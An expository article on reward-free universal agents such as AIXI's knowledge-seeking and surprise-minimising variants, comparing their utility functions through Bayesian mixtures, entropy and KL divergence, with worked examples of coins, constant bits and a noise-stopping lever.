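# Knowledge-seeking and surprise-minimising universal agents

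## Agents that act without external reward

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment in a very large class, usually every environment that a computer could simulate. It plans using its beliefs about which of these environments it is in. The best-known universal agent, AIXI, acts to collect reward. Others receive no reward and act on an objective that their designer has built in. A knowledge-seeking agent acts to learn which environment it is in, while a surprise-minimising agent acts so that its observations are easy to predict. These objectives are not exact opposites, because observations can be hard to predict either when the agent still has something to learn or when the environment is random. The randomness matters only to the surprise-minimising agent's objective.

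### Actions, observations and histories

In the theory, an agent takes an action at each time step and the environment returns an observation. The list of all actions and observations so far is the history. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its history is all the data it has ever received or sent out. An agent that works for reward also receives a number, the reward, with each observation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an overview of AIXI, splits every input into an observation and a reward, and defines the agent's task as maximising the sum of its future rewards.

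A policy gives the next action, or a probability for each available action, for every possible history. An environment assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. A candidate environment is usually written ν (the Greek letter nu). Below, ν(e) is the probability that ν assigns to observation e given the history and the latest action, which the notation omits.

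These definitions assume very little. Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from reward, assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs for its next decision. Leike drops that assumption, and also the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake. An action's effects may therefore depend on something that happened a million steps ago, and some actions may lead into traps. Leike still assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Leike calls this the dualistic model and points out that it suits a chess program better than a robot, whose own computer is part of the world it acts on.

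An environment is deterministic if it gives probability 1 to a single observation after every history and action. Otherwise it is stochastic. The randomness may come from the environment, faulty sensors, or errors in the model. The distinction matters for learning because one wrong prediction rules out a candidate in a deterministic environment, whereas an unlikely observation in a stochastic one only makes the candidate less credible.

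### Candidate environments and the mixture

The agent does not know its true environment. It starts instead from a class of candidates, which may be infinite but must be countable (the theory must be able to number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), and it gives each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν), its degree of belief in ν before it has seen anything. The weights add up to 1. To predict the next observation, the agent averages the predictions of all the candidates by weight:

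ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e), summed over every candidate ν.

This average, ξ (xi), is the mixture. After each observation the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

new w(ν) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e).

A candidate gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

An agent watching coin tosses might give a weight of ½ to each of two candidates, a fair coin and a coin with two heads. The mixture then gives heads a probability of ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾. If heads comes up, the weight of the fair coin falls to ⅓ and that of the two-headed coin rises to ⅔. If tails comes up, the weight of the two-headed coin falls to zero and stays there, because each update multiplies the existing weight. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, Aslanides (2016) therefore requires every candidate to start with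 a weight above zero.

The one strong assumption here is that the true environment is in the class. Leike considers this assumption weak once the class contains every computable environment, because quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable theories and nothing suggests that the physical universe is incomputable. Under this assumption, the mixture's estimate of how much reward the agent's policy will bring converges to the truth, whatever that policy is. But its predictions about actions that the agent never takes may remain wrong, which causes AIXI's trouble with exploration.

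The framework is still in use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents learning together, restates the class of environments, the mixture over that class, and the agent that acts optimally in the mixture.

### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

With infinitely many candidates, the agent needs a principled way to assign prior weights. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving simpler candidates more weight. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(ν), the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. Solomonoff's prior gives each candidate a weight proportional to 2 to the power −K(ν), so a candidate with a 10-bit program weighs 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Every candidate that fits the evidence keeps some weight, however complicated it is.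 The prior works very well for pure prediction. Leike gives a bound for infinite sequences that some program generates: the total number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4 times the program's length in bits, or about 1,400 errors for a 1,000-bit program. The prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. There is also no algorithm that computes K.

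AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds action to Solomonoff's predictor. It uses Solomonoff's prior over computable environments and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture, ξ, discounting later rewards so that the sum stays finite. The calculation forms a tree of possible futures, in which actions alternate with the observations that might follow them. AIXI chooses the best action at each of its own turns and averages over the possible observations, weighted by ξ, at each of the environment's. It also updates its beliefs along each branch, so the plan accounts for what it would learn. AIXI therefore explores, but only where it expects exploration to increase its reward.

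Nobody can run AIXI or any other agent that needs Solomonoff's prior. Aslanides begins *AIXIjs*, the web introduction to the same software, with the question these agents answer: what would rational behaviour be if one assumed very little about the environment and had unlimited computation? Programs that approximate AIXI exist, but Leike notes that systems based on neural networks easily outperform them. He takes AIXI to be "descriptive rather than prescriptive", an abstraction from whatever a strong AI might turn out to be, not a plan for building one. The agents without reward are also descriptive in this sense. They show what behaviour an objective leads to when poor learning or shallow planning cannot explain it.

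### Surprise in bits

Both of the reward-free objectives rest on three quantities from information theory. With logarithms to base 2, all three come out in bits.

The surprisal of a single observation e measures how unexpected it was. It equals −log₂ ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability the agent gave to e. Heads from a coin that the agent believes to be fair has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an observation to which the agent gave a probability of ⅛ has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the world, so two agents can assign different surprisals to the same toss.

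Entropy is the average surprisal for an agent whose probabilities are correct. For a distribution p it is

Ent(p) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra average surprisal that comes from using the wrong probabilities. If p is the true distribution and q the one the agent predicts with, then

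KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

If a coin is fair and the agent gives heads a probability of ¾, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q agree. Swapping p and q generally changes the result (here to about 0.19 bits), so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The last coin also shows why "surprise" is an ambiguous thing to seek or avoid. The agent's average surprisal is 1.21 bits per toss. Of this, 0.21 bits comes from its mistaken belief and would disappear if it learned that the coin was fair. The other 1 bit is noise, the part of expected surprisal that would remain even if the agent knew its true environment.

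### Why take the reward away

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward signal as given, and Leike says explicitly that where the signal originates is not his concern. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it relies on rewards that some "teacher" must define in order to set it a task. Orseau (2014) goes further in the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, where he says one can argue that, from the standpoint of artificial general intelligence, a definition that needs a teacher is an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. His replacement acts only to explore its world, which places it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor, which learns but never acts.

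These agents replace the reward with a utility function, a formula that the agent applies to its own history and beliefs. Learning and planning stay the same. Aslanides argues that knowledge is an attractive utility because, once the class of environments and the prior are fixed, how much the agent has learned is an objective quantity, whereas a reward signal is arbitrary. A person still has to choose the class, the prior and the utility function, so the teacher now influences the agent through its design instead of by grading it while it runs.

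Orseau's other reason was that AIXI can stop exploring too early. He had proved that in the class of all computable environments, an agent like AIXI can end up permanently short of the best achievable reward, which he called the good enough effect. Leike sets out the argument using a small environment with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of ½ at every step. The other sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and is longer the later the agent enters it. If an agent kept entering the corridor, its estimates would become more accurate, and the value it assigned to each new visit would shrink towards zero. But the agent always keeps some belief in the true environment, and that belief alone guarantees the safe action a certain minimum value. The corridor's estimated value eventually falls below that minimum, and the agent never enters it again.

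So far the agent has made no mistake. But another computable environment behaves identically up to that point and then changes, so that the unused action leads to the maximum reward of 1. The agent never takes that action after the change, so it never discovers the change and keeps earning ½ per step forever.

A bad prior can cause a worse failure. Leike and Hutter constructed one that puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from it, so it never finds out whether the punishment was real. In both cases the agent passes up the experiment that would have corrected its beliefs, because it expects to lose more reward than it would gain. An agent whose utility is knowledge has no reward to give up, so it faces no trade-off between exploring and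 collecting reward.

The objection about the teacher applies to any agent that relies on external reward. It supports knowledge-seeking and surprise-minimising agents equally, because both compute their utility from their own predictions and beliefs. The argument from exploration supports only the knowledge seeker. Nothing so far gives a surprise minimiser a reason to enter the corridor, and if it can already predict what the safe action brings, it has some reason to stay out.

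The knowledge-seeking agent chooses the actions from which it expects to learn the most about which environment it is in. The surprise-minimising agent chooses the actions whose results it expects to find most probable when they arrive. If both agents already know that a coin is fair, the knowledge-seeking agent has nothing to gain from tossing it. The surprise-minimising agent expects one bit of surprisal from every toss, so it would prefer a coin with two heads.

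## The objectives defined side by side

The two agents disagree about the coin only because they score its results differently. A comparison can keep their beliefs and planning equation fixed and change only the utility formula.

### The common planning equation

Let h be the history so far and a an action that the agent is considering. The value of a is

value(h, a) = Σ ξ(e) · [γ · u(hae) + max value(hae, a′)], summed over every possible observation e.

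Here ξ(e) is the mixture's probability for e after history h and action a. The history hae is h followed by a and e, u is its utility, and γ is the weight the agent puts on that time step. The maximum runs over the next action a′, whose value comes from the same equation one step later. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

This equation defines AIXI if u is the latest reward and the candidates' weights come from Solomonoff's prior. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* is about agents that can tamper with their own inputs and code. It defines four universal agents with an equation of this form, varying only the utility and the weights on future steps. Aslanides reports that some of his software agents differ by one line of code.

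The weights on future steps can change behaviour too. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent counts each of the next m steps equally, whereas their knowledge-seeking agent counts only the step m steps ahead. The comparison below uses the same weights for every agent, so any difference in behaviour comes from the utility.

All the utilities below depend on what the agent would believe at the point in the imagined future being evaluated, so the same observation can have a different utility the tenth time it occurs than the first.

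### Utility for improbable observations

Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents suit deterministic environments. There, each candidate either predicts an observation with certainty or rules it out, so ξ(h), the probability that the mixture gave to the whole history, is the total prior weight of the candidates that still fit. The agent can lower ξ(h) only by eliminating candidates. Two utilities reward it for doing so:

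Square-KSA: u = −ξ(h)

Shannon-KSA: u = −log₂ ξ(h)

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), a survey with experiments, defines the utilities of both knowledge-seeking agents (KSAs) on the whole history, as above. Aslanides's thesis instead scores each new observation separately, with −ξ(e) for Square-KSA and −log₂ ξ(e) for Shannon-KSA. For Shannon-KSA, the separate scores add up to the score of the whole history, because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its observations and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. This is not true for Square-KSA, so its two versions are different agents. The rest of this comparison scores observations separately.

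Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA are named after their expected utilities. Under the agent's own mixture ξ, the expected utility of the next observation is −Σ ξ(e)² for Square-KSA and the Shannon entropy of ξ for Shannon-KSA. Both are highest when ξ assigns every observation the same probability.

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA differ most in how they value rare observations. Observations with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million have nearly the same Square utility (−0.001 and −0.000001), but their Shannon utilities are about 10 and 20 bits. The agents can therefore prefer different actions. If one action leads to two equally likely observations, and another leads to a familiar observation with probability 0.75 or to one of 25 rare observations with probability 0.01 each, Square-KSA prefers the first action (an expected utility of −0.50 against about −0.57), while Shannon-KSA prefers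 the second (about 1.97 bits against 1 bit).

Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper bound, and Aslanides and colleagues point out that an agent with unbounded utility may have no optimal policy. If the set of possible observations is finite, this problem doesn't arise for any single step, because the entropy of ξ can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible observations.

The probabilities that a universal mixture assigns to the next observation can add up to less than 1, because the usual class of candidates includes programs that may stop producing output. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example with two equally credible candidates and two actions. After one action, each candidate produces an observation with probability 0.1, and that observation reveals which candidate is true. After the other, both produce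 the same observation with probability 0.5. The entropy formula gives the informative action 0.432 and the uninformative one 0.5, so the agent chooses the action that teaches it nothing. Leike and Hutter prevent this by rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1. The informative action then scores 1 bit and the uninformative one scores 0. Everything below assumes a mixture rescaled in this way.

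### Utility for learning

In a random environment an observation can be improbable without ruling anything out. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore designed KL-KSA, which does not count noise as information. Its utility is the information gain. Aslanides and colleagues define this as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

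u = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e).

This entropy measures how undecided the agent is among candidates. It is zero if one candidate has all the weight, and 10 bits if 1,024 candidates share the weight equally.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a paper that puts several reward-free objectives into one notation, instead defines KL-KSA's information gain as a KL divergence between the beliefs after and before the observation. If w(ν|e) is the weight of candidate ν after e, then

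u = KL(w after e ‖ w before e) = Σ w(ν|e) · log₂ (w(ν|e) / w(ν)), summed over every candidate ν.

The fall in entropy and the divergence can disagree about a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a machine works. A working machine shows a red light one time in ten and a green light otherwise, and a broken machine shows red nine times in ten. The agent then gives red a probability of 0.18. If the light is red, the agent becomes completely undecided:

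| Light | Probability under ξ | Fall in entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.18 | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Green | 0.82 | 0.37 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Average under ξ | | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

Red makes the agent less certain, so the entropy of its beliefs rises and the first formula gives a negative utility. The divergence is large and positive because the agent's beliefs have changed a lot.

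The averages agree whatever the numbers. By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) · w(ν|e) equals w(ν) · ν(e), and the probabilities ν(e) add up to 1 over all observations. The average of the weight that the agent expects to give ν after the next observation is therefore the weight it gives ν now. The expected divergence consists of two sums:

Σ ξ(e) Σ w(ν|e) · log₂ w(ν|e) − Σ ξ(e) Σ w(ν|e) · log₂ w(ν).

The first sum is the negative of the expected entropy after the observation. In the second sum, w(ν|e) averages to w(ν), so subtracting the second sum adds the entropy before the observation. The result is the expected decrease in entropy.

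KL-KSA behaves identically with either formula because the planning equation uses only averages under ξ. Under the true environment, the averages can differ. If the machine does work, red appears one time in ten, and entropy falls by 0.28 bits on average, while the average divergence is 0.16 bits. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, warn that the literature is misleading on a related point. Expected information gain is one quantity when an agent imagines outcomes from its own model to choose an action, and another when it acts and updates its model on what happens.

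The divergence also has the advantage of staying finite. The entropy of beliefs over infinitely many candidates can be infinite, which leaves a fall in entropy undefined. Observing e multiplies each candidate's weight by at most 1/ξ(e), so the divergence is at most the surprisal of e.

Aslanides derives one more expression for the expected information gain:

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ), summed over every candidate ν.

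(The 2017 survey prints this formula with the updated weights, but the derivation in the thesis gives the current weights, which are correct.) Each divergence is the average extra surprisal from predicting with ξ if ν is true. If all the credible candidates make the same prediction about an action, ξ does too, and every divergence is zero. KL-KSA therefore looks for actions whose results its candidates predict differently.

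*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* expresses the value of a plan for this agent as the mutual information between the future observations and the environment, given the planned actions. Mutual information is symmetric, so the observations would provide as many bits of information about the environment as knowing the environment would provide about the observations.

### Utility for predictable observations

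The published universal agent closest to a surprise minimiser is Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent. Before each observation it predicts whichever one its mixture considers most probable, and then

u = 1 if the prediction was correct, and u = 0 otherwise.

The prediction-seeking agent's expected utility at each step is the probability of the most likely observation, max ξ(e), and over a plan it maximises the expected number of correct predictions. Ring and Orseau also define a version of each agent that knows the true environment. The prediction-seeking version uses this knowledge only to plan and still predicts with the learner's probabilities. Even when it knows which observation an action will produce, it gets utility only if the learner's mixture would have predicted that observation.

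A wrong prediction costs this agent the same whether the observation was its second guess or something it thought almost impossible. A smoother surprise minimiser has the utility

u = log₂ ξ(e).

This log ξ agent is Shannon-KSA with the sign of its utility reversed. It was constructed for this comparison and is not a published design. Its utility is 0 for an observation that it considered certain and falls without limit as the observation's probability approaches zero. Its expected utility is minus the entropy of ξ. The prediction-seeking agent and the log ξ agent both do best when ξ gives a single observation probability 1, but they can disagree when no observation is certain. In the earlier choice, the prediction-seeking agent would take the action that usually leads to the familiar observation, since it would be right 75% of the time instead of 50%. The log ξ agent would take the action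 with two equally likely observations, because it expects 1 bit of surprisal instead of 1.97.

Leike describes a "twin sister" of AIXI that minimises expected reward instead of maximising it. Leike notes that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. The log ξ agent, which reverses the sign of Shannon-KSA's utility, likewise needs all of Shannon-KSA's learning and planning.

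Ring and Orseau describe their knowledge-seeking agent as "in many ways the opposite of the prediction-seeking agent". The knowledge-seeking agent has the same utility as Square-KSA on the whole history, and the candidates are deterministic programs. Whether the contrast also holds when the candidates contain randomness depends on what makes an observation surprising.

### Splitting expected surprisal

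Aslanides separates uncertainty from noise by labelling the two factors in each term of the mixture. A weight w(ν) strictly between 0 and 1 represents uncertainty about ν, and a probability ν(e) strictly between 0 and 1 represents noise within ν. Calculating the amount of each takes three further steps.

Take one candidate ν and one observation e that ν considers possible. Adding and subtracting log₂ ν(e) gives

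−log₂ ξ(e) = log₂ (ν(e) / ξ(e)) − log₂ ν(e).

Next, suppose that ν is the true environment and average over the observations it would produce. The average of the first term on the right is the KL divergence from the previous section, and the average of −log₂ ν(e) is the entropy of ν:

average surprisal if ν is true = KL(ν‖ξ) + Ent(ν).

The agent does not know which candidate is true, so the last step averages over all of them by their weights. On the left, averaging the observations of every candidate by weight is the same as drawing them from ξ, so the left side becomes the entropy of ξ:

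Ent(ξ) = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν).

The first sum on the right is the expected information gain, and the second is the noise that the agent expects. In words:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + expected noise.

For the machine with the red light, the expected surprisal is 0.68 bits, of which 0.21 are information gain and 0.47 are noise.

Aubret and colleagues rearrange the same relation so that information gain is the log probability of the next state under the true model minus its log probability under the agent's own model, averaged over outcomes. They observe that to make this difference large, an agent must reach places that are more deterministic than it thinks they are.

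The expected noise is the agent's own estimate, so it can be wrong, and it depends on the class of candidates. For example, a pseudo-random generator's starting number fully determines its output, even if the agent doesn't know that number. An agent whose class contains a candidate for each possible starting number can treat the sequence as something to learn, but an agent whose only candidate is a fair coin treats it as pure noise.

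### What each agent does with the two parts

Shannon-KSA's expected utility is the full expected surprisal, so it values one bit of noise as much as one bit of information. KL-KSA's expected utility is the information gain alone. The log ξ agent loses one bit of utility for each bit of noise or information.

If the log ξ agent and Shannon-KSA have the same beliefs and the same weights on future steps, they therefore rank plans in exactly opposite orders. This is not true of the log ξ agent and KL-KSA, which can share a preference. Suppose one action offers 0.2 bits of information and no noise, and another offers 0.1 bits of information and 1 bit of noise. Both agents prefer the first action, KL-KSA because it teaches more and the log ξ agent because its total surprisal is lower. The exact opposite of KL-KSA would have the negative of the information gain as its utility. It would avoid learning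 but would be indifferent to watching a coin it already knew to be fair.

When every candidate environment is deterministic, the noise term is zero, so Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA have the same expected utility. The log ξ agent's expected utility is the negative of theirs.

The other two agents need their own accounting, because their expected utilities are not entropies. Square-KSA's has a similar split:

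1 − Σ ξ(e)² = Σ w(ν) · (1 − Σ ν(e)²) + Σ w(ν) · Σ (ν(e) − ξ(e))².

The left side is Square-KSA's expected utility plus 1, and the constant doesn't affect its choices. On the right, the first sum measures noise within the candidates, and the second measures how much their predictions differ. Square-KSA seeks both. The prediction-seeking agent avoids noise that makes its best guess less reliable, but it avoids uncertainty about the environment only if different candidates would lead to different best guesses. If a coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time, the agent guesses heads in both cases, so knowing which coin it has would not make its next guess more accurate.

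| Agent | Utility of observation e | Attitude to noise | Attitude to the unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA | −ξ(e) | Seeks it | Seeks it |
| Shannon-KSA | −log₂ ξ(e) | Seeks it | Seeks it |
| KL-KSA | Information gain from e | Indifferent | Seeks it |
| Prediction-seeking agent | 1 if e was the predicted observation, otherwise 0 | Avoids it if it makes the best guess less reliable | Avoids it if candidates disagree about the best guess |
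| log ξ agent | log₂ ξ(e) | Avoids it | Avoids it |

The attitudes in the table concern the utility of a single step, and over a longer plan the log ξ agent may still choose to learn. The identity holds for plans of any length if e stands for the whole sequence of future observations under a given policy. The agent cannot expect to gain more information in total than the entropy of its present beliefs. With 1,024 equally credible candidates, for example, it can expect to learn at most 10 bits, however long it lives. The total noise can grow without limit, because a fair coin adds another bit at every toss.

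If the agent counts all steps of a long plan equally, noise can therefore come to dominate. For Shannon-KSA, a rich enough source of noise eventually outweighs everything the rest of the world could teach it. Aslanides compares the result to an agent that never tires of watching a detuned television. The log ξ agent, by contrast, wants to avoid noise, and it can accept a few bits of surprisal now to find out which of its options is quiet if that spares it many bits later. It seeks to learn only if it expects to save more surprisal than learning adds, whereas KL-KSA values learning even without such a saving.

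### Four meanings of "surprise"

So far, surprise has meant surprisal under the agent's learned predictions, which falls as the agent learns to expect a recurring event. Other literatures use the word for different quantities, and an agent that minimises one may be indifferent to another or even maximise it.

In active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, surprise can mean surprisal under a fixed distribution of preferred outcomes. An outcome has high probability in that distribution if the agent prefers it, whether or not the agent expects it. For an agent that strongly prefers warmth, cold remains surprising in this sense even after many winters. Minimising this kind of surprise is closer to pursuing a goal than to seeking predictable observations.

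Some learning algorithms measure how improbable a state is among those the agent has recently visited. Aubret and colleagues classify this quantity as novelty and survey methods that reward it. SMiRL, a surprise-minimising algorithm, rewards familiar states instead. Familiarity differs from predictability. An agent that has read a map may predict precisely what is behind a door it has never opened, so the room is novel but has low surprisal. If the agent has spent all week in front of a television showing static, that room is familiar, but each new frame is still unpredictable.

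"Bayesian surprise" is the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Aubret and colleagues take this definition from Itti and Baldi and use it for surprise throughout their survey. Bayesian surprise is the divergence form of information gain, so an agent that maximises it is a KL-KSA. The red light on the machine has a surprisal of 2.47 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits.

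## A worked example with coins and a lever

We can work out exactly what each agent does in a small world using only the split of expected surprisal into information gain and noise. In the first case below, the agents choose different things to watch. In the second, the knowledge-seeking agent and the surprise-minimising agent take the same action for different reasons.

In both cases the agent lives for a fixed number of steps and counts them all equally. Leike and Hutter define the values of Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA this way too, for a finite lifetime and in bits. The surprise minimiser is the log ξ agent.

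### Four sources to watch

At each step the agent watches one of four sources:

- a fair coin, which the agent knows to be fair
- a constant bit, which is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes
- a blank signal, which is always the same
- a biased coin, which lands heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, each with probability ½.

Watching a source doesn't affect it, and no source carries information about another.

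Only the biased coin needs a calculation. Before the first look, the agent gives heads a probability of ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5, so it expects 1 bit of surprisal. If it knew which way the coin leaned, it would still expect 0.469 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten. The remaining 0.531 bits are the expected information gain.

| Source, first look | Expected surprisal | Noise | Information gain |
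|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blank signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased coin | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

Three of the sources have the same expected surprisal, so Shannon-KSA is indifferent between them. KL-KSA prefers the constant bit. The log ξ agent prefers the blank signal.

The agent learns all it can about the constant bit from one look, but it can learn more about the biased coin from a second. Suppose the coin lands heads the first time. The agent is now 90% sure that the coin leans towards heads, and it gives heads a probability of 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 on the next toss. Its expected surprisal falls to 0.680 bits. Noise still accounts for 0.469 of those bits, so the agent expects to gain 0.211 bits of information from a second look.

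The value of a third look depends on whether the second toss matches the first. If it does, the agent is almost 99% sure of the lean and expects to gain 0.030 bits. If it doesn't, the agent is back to even odds and expects to gain 0.531 bits. These cases have probabilities 0.82 and 0.18, so the average gain is 0.120 bits. The fourth look adds 0.060 bits on average, and the gains keep shrinking because the total can't exceed the 1 bit needed to settle which way the coin leans.

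### The best plans for ten steps

Suppose the agent has ten steps. The table compares some plans.

| Plan | Information gain | Noise | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bit once, biased coin nine times | 1.995 | 4.221 | 6.216 |
| Fair coin ten times | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair coin eight times, constant bit once, biased coin once | 1.531 | 8.469 | 10 |
| Constant bit ten times | 1 | 0 | 1 |
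| Blank signal ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KL-KSA chooses the first plan. It looks once at the constant bit because no look at the biased coin can gain as much. It spends the other nine steps on the biased coin because another toss always has some expected information gain. Even after eight heads in a row, the next toss has an expected gain of about 0.00000006 bits, while the other sources have none. An observer would see KL-KSA spend nine of its ten steps on a source that is mostly noise, even though it doesn't value the noise.

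Shannon-KSA can get at most 1 bit of surprisal per step. The fair coin gives 1 bit every time, while the constant bit and the biased coin do so only on the first look. Shannon-KSA therefore spends at least eight steps on the fair coin. It is indifferent between the two plans with 10 bits of surprisal, although it learns 1.531 bits from one and nothing from the other. Square-KSA also spends at least eight steps on the fair coin.

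The log ξ agent watches the blank signal for all ten steps and never learns the value of the constant bit. Learning it would add 1 bit of surprise and wouldn't reduce later surprise, because the constant bit would then be only as predictable as the blank signal. The prediction-seeking agent makes the same choice, since the blank signal lets it predict all ten observations correctly.

Without the blank signal, the log ξ agent looks at the constant bit, because every remaining source has a surprisal of 1 bit at first and only the constant bit has none afterwards. KL-KSA also looks at the constant bit first if it has even a slight preference for learning sooner. The two agents then differ at the second step, when KL-KSA moves on to the biased coin and the log ξ agent stays with the constant bit.

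The totals in the table are sums of expected gains. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, prove that information gain, measured as a divergence, adds up across steps only in expectation. For example, if the biased coin lands heads and then tails, the first toss changes the agent's beliefs by 0.531 bits and the second by 0.737 bits, for a total of 1.27 bits. But the agent's beliefs are now the same as they were at the start, so it has learned nothing about the coin's lean. The gains can serve as rewards while the agent is planning, but adding them up afterwards doesn't measure what it has learned.

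Sun and colleagues also give an example of a coin that always has more information to provide. Its probability of heads can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally credible at first, and the expected total information gain grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. The first look at this coin yields 0.279 bits, about half as much as the first look at the biased coin. But the gains from the biased coin shrink much faster, so a KL-KSA with a long enough lifetime would spend most of its looks on the coin with the unknown probability.

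### A lever that may stop the noise

In the second case there is only one source. The agent hears a fair coin flip at every step, and it can pull a lever at any time. The lever is connected with probability ½. If it is connected, pulling it replaces the flips with silence from that step on. Otherwise the flips continue however often the agent pulls it. The agent can tell silence apart from heads and tails.

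If the agent never pulls, it expects 1 bit of surprisal per step, or m bits over m steps. If it pulls at the first step, it gives silence a probability of ½ and heads and tails ¼ each, so it expects 1.5 bits at that step. Each later step has an expected surprisal of 0 if the lever worked and 1 bit if it didn't, or half a bit on average. The total is

1.5 + (m − 1)/2 = 1 + m/2.

This is less than m if m is greater than 2. An agent with three or more steps left therefore pulls the lever at once. With two steps left it is indifferent, and with one it leaves the lever alone. For a lifetime of ten steps the figures are:

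| When the agent pulls | Information gain | Noise | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Step 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Step 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Never | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The log ξ agent pulls the lever at step 1, preferring an even chance of 1 or 11 bits of total surprisal to a certain 10 bits. If the lever works, the silence has a surprisal of 1 bit and nothing surprises the agent again. If it doesn't, the agent hears a flip to which it had given a probability of ¼, which has a surprisal of 2 bits, and nine more flips bring the total to 11.

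KL-KSA values the pull at 1 bit whenever it happens, because the pull always settles whether the lever is connected. If all steps have equal weight, KL-KSA is indifferent to when it pulls, as long as it does so before its life ends. If it gives even slightly more weight to earlier steps, it pulls at step 1, as the log ξ agent does.

Shannon-KSA also gains utility from the bit of information, but it would lose utility if the flips stopped. It therefore waits until step 10 to pull the lever, when silence can remove very little noise, and its expected total is 10.5 bits.

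The prediction-seeking agent also pulls at once. Without the lever, it would predict half of the ten flips correctly. If it pulls, it predicts silence at step 1 and is right half the time, then expects to be right three times in four over the other nine steps, for a total of 7.25 correct predictions. Because the prediction-seeking agent scores all wrong predictions alike, pulling is worthwhile with only two steps remaining, whereas the log ξ agent needs three.

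### Information as a means

The log ξ agent pulls the lever even though the information it gains adds to the expected surprisal it minimises. At m = 10, pulling immediately adds 1 bit of information gain and removes 5 bits of noise. The information adds surprisal only once, whereas the reduction in noise grows with each remaining step.

The same comparison works for other levers. If the lever works with probability p, the pull is expected to yield H(p) bits of information, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It also removes an expected p · m bits of noise. The log ξ agent therefore pulls if

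H(p) < p · m.

| Probability that the lever works | Information gain from pulling | Fewest steps for which the log ξ agent pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 12 |

The middle column is both the value of the pull to KL-KSA and the penalty the log ξ agent expects from it. KL-KSA therefore values a lever that works nine times in ten exactly as much as one that works one time in ten, while the log ξ agent much prefers the first. The last column shows that the log ξ agent tries a lever that will almost certainly fail even with only twelve steps left, because an expected failure hardly surprises it.

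Agents that work for reward explore for a similar reason. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study a gambler who repeatedly chooses between two coins and earns a reward for every win. One coin is fair, and the gambler learns nothing by playing it. The other wins either more or less than half the time, and the gambler doesn't know which. They find that the best strategy sometimes plays the uncertain coin even when the gambler believes the fair one is more likely to win.

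Suppose the gambler has two plays left, and the uncertain coin wins 90% of the time with probability 0.4 and 10% of the time with probability 0.6. Its chance of winning the next play is 0.42, against 0.5 for the fair coin. Playing the fair coin twice brings 1 win on average. If the gambler instead starts with the uncertain coin, stays with it after a win and switches after a loss, the average is 0.42 + 0.42 · 0.786 + 0.58 · 0.5 = 1.04 wins, where 0.786 is the chance that the uncertain coin wins again after a win. With only one play left, the gambler would choose the fair coin.

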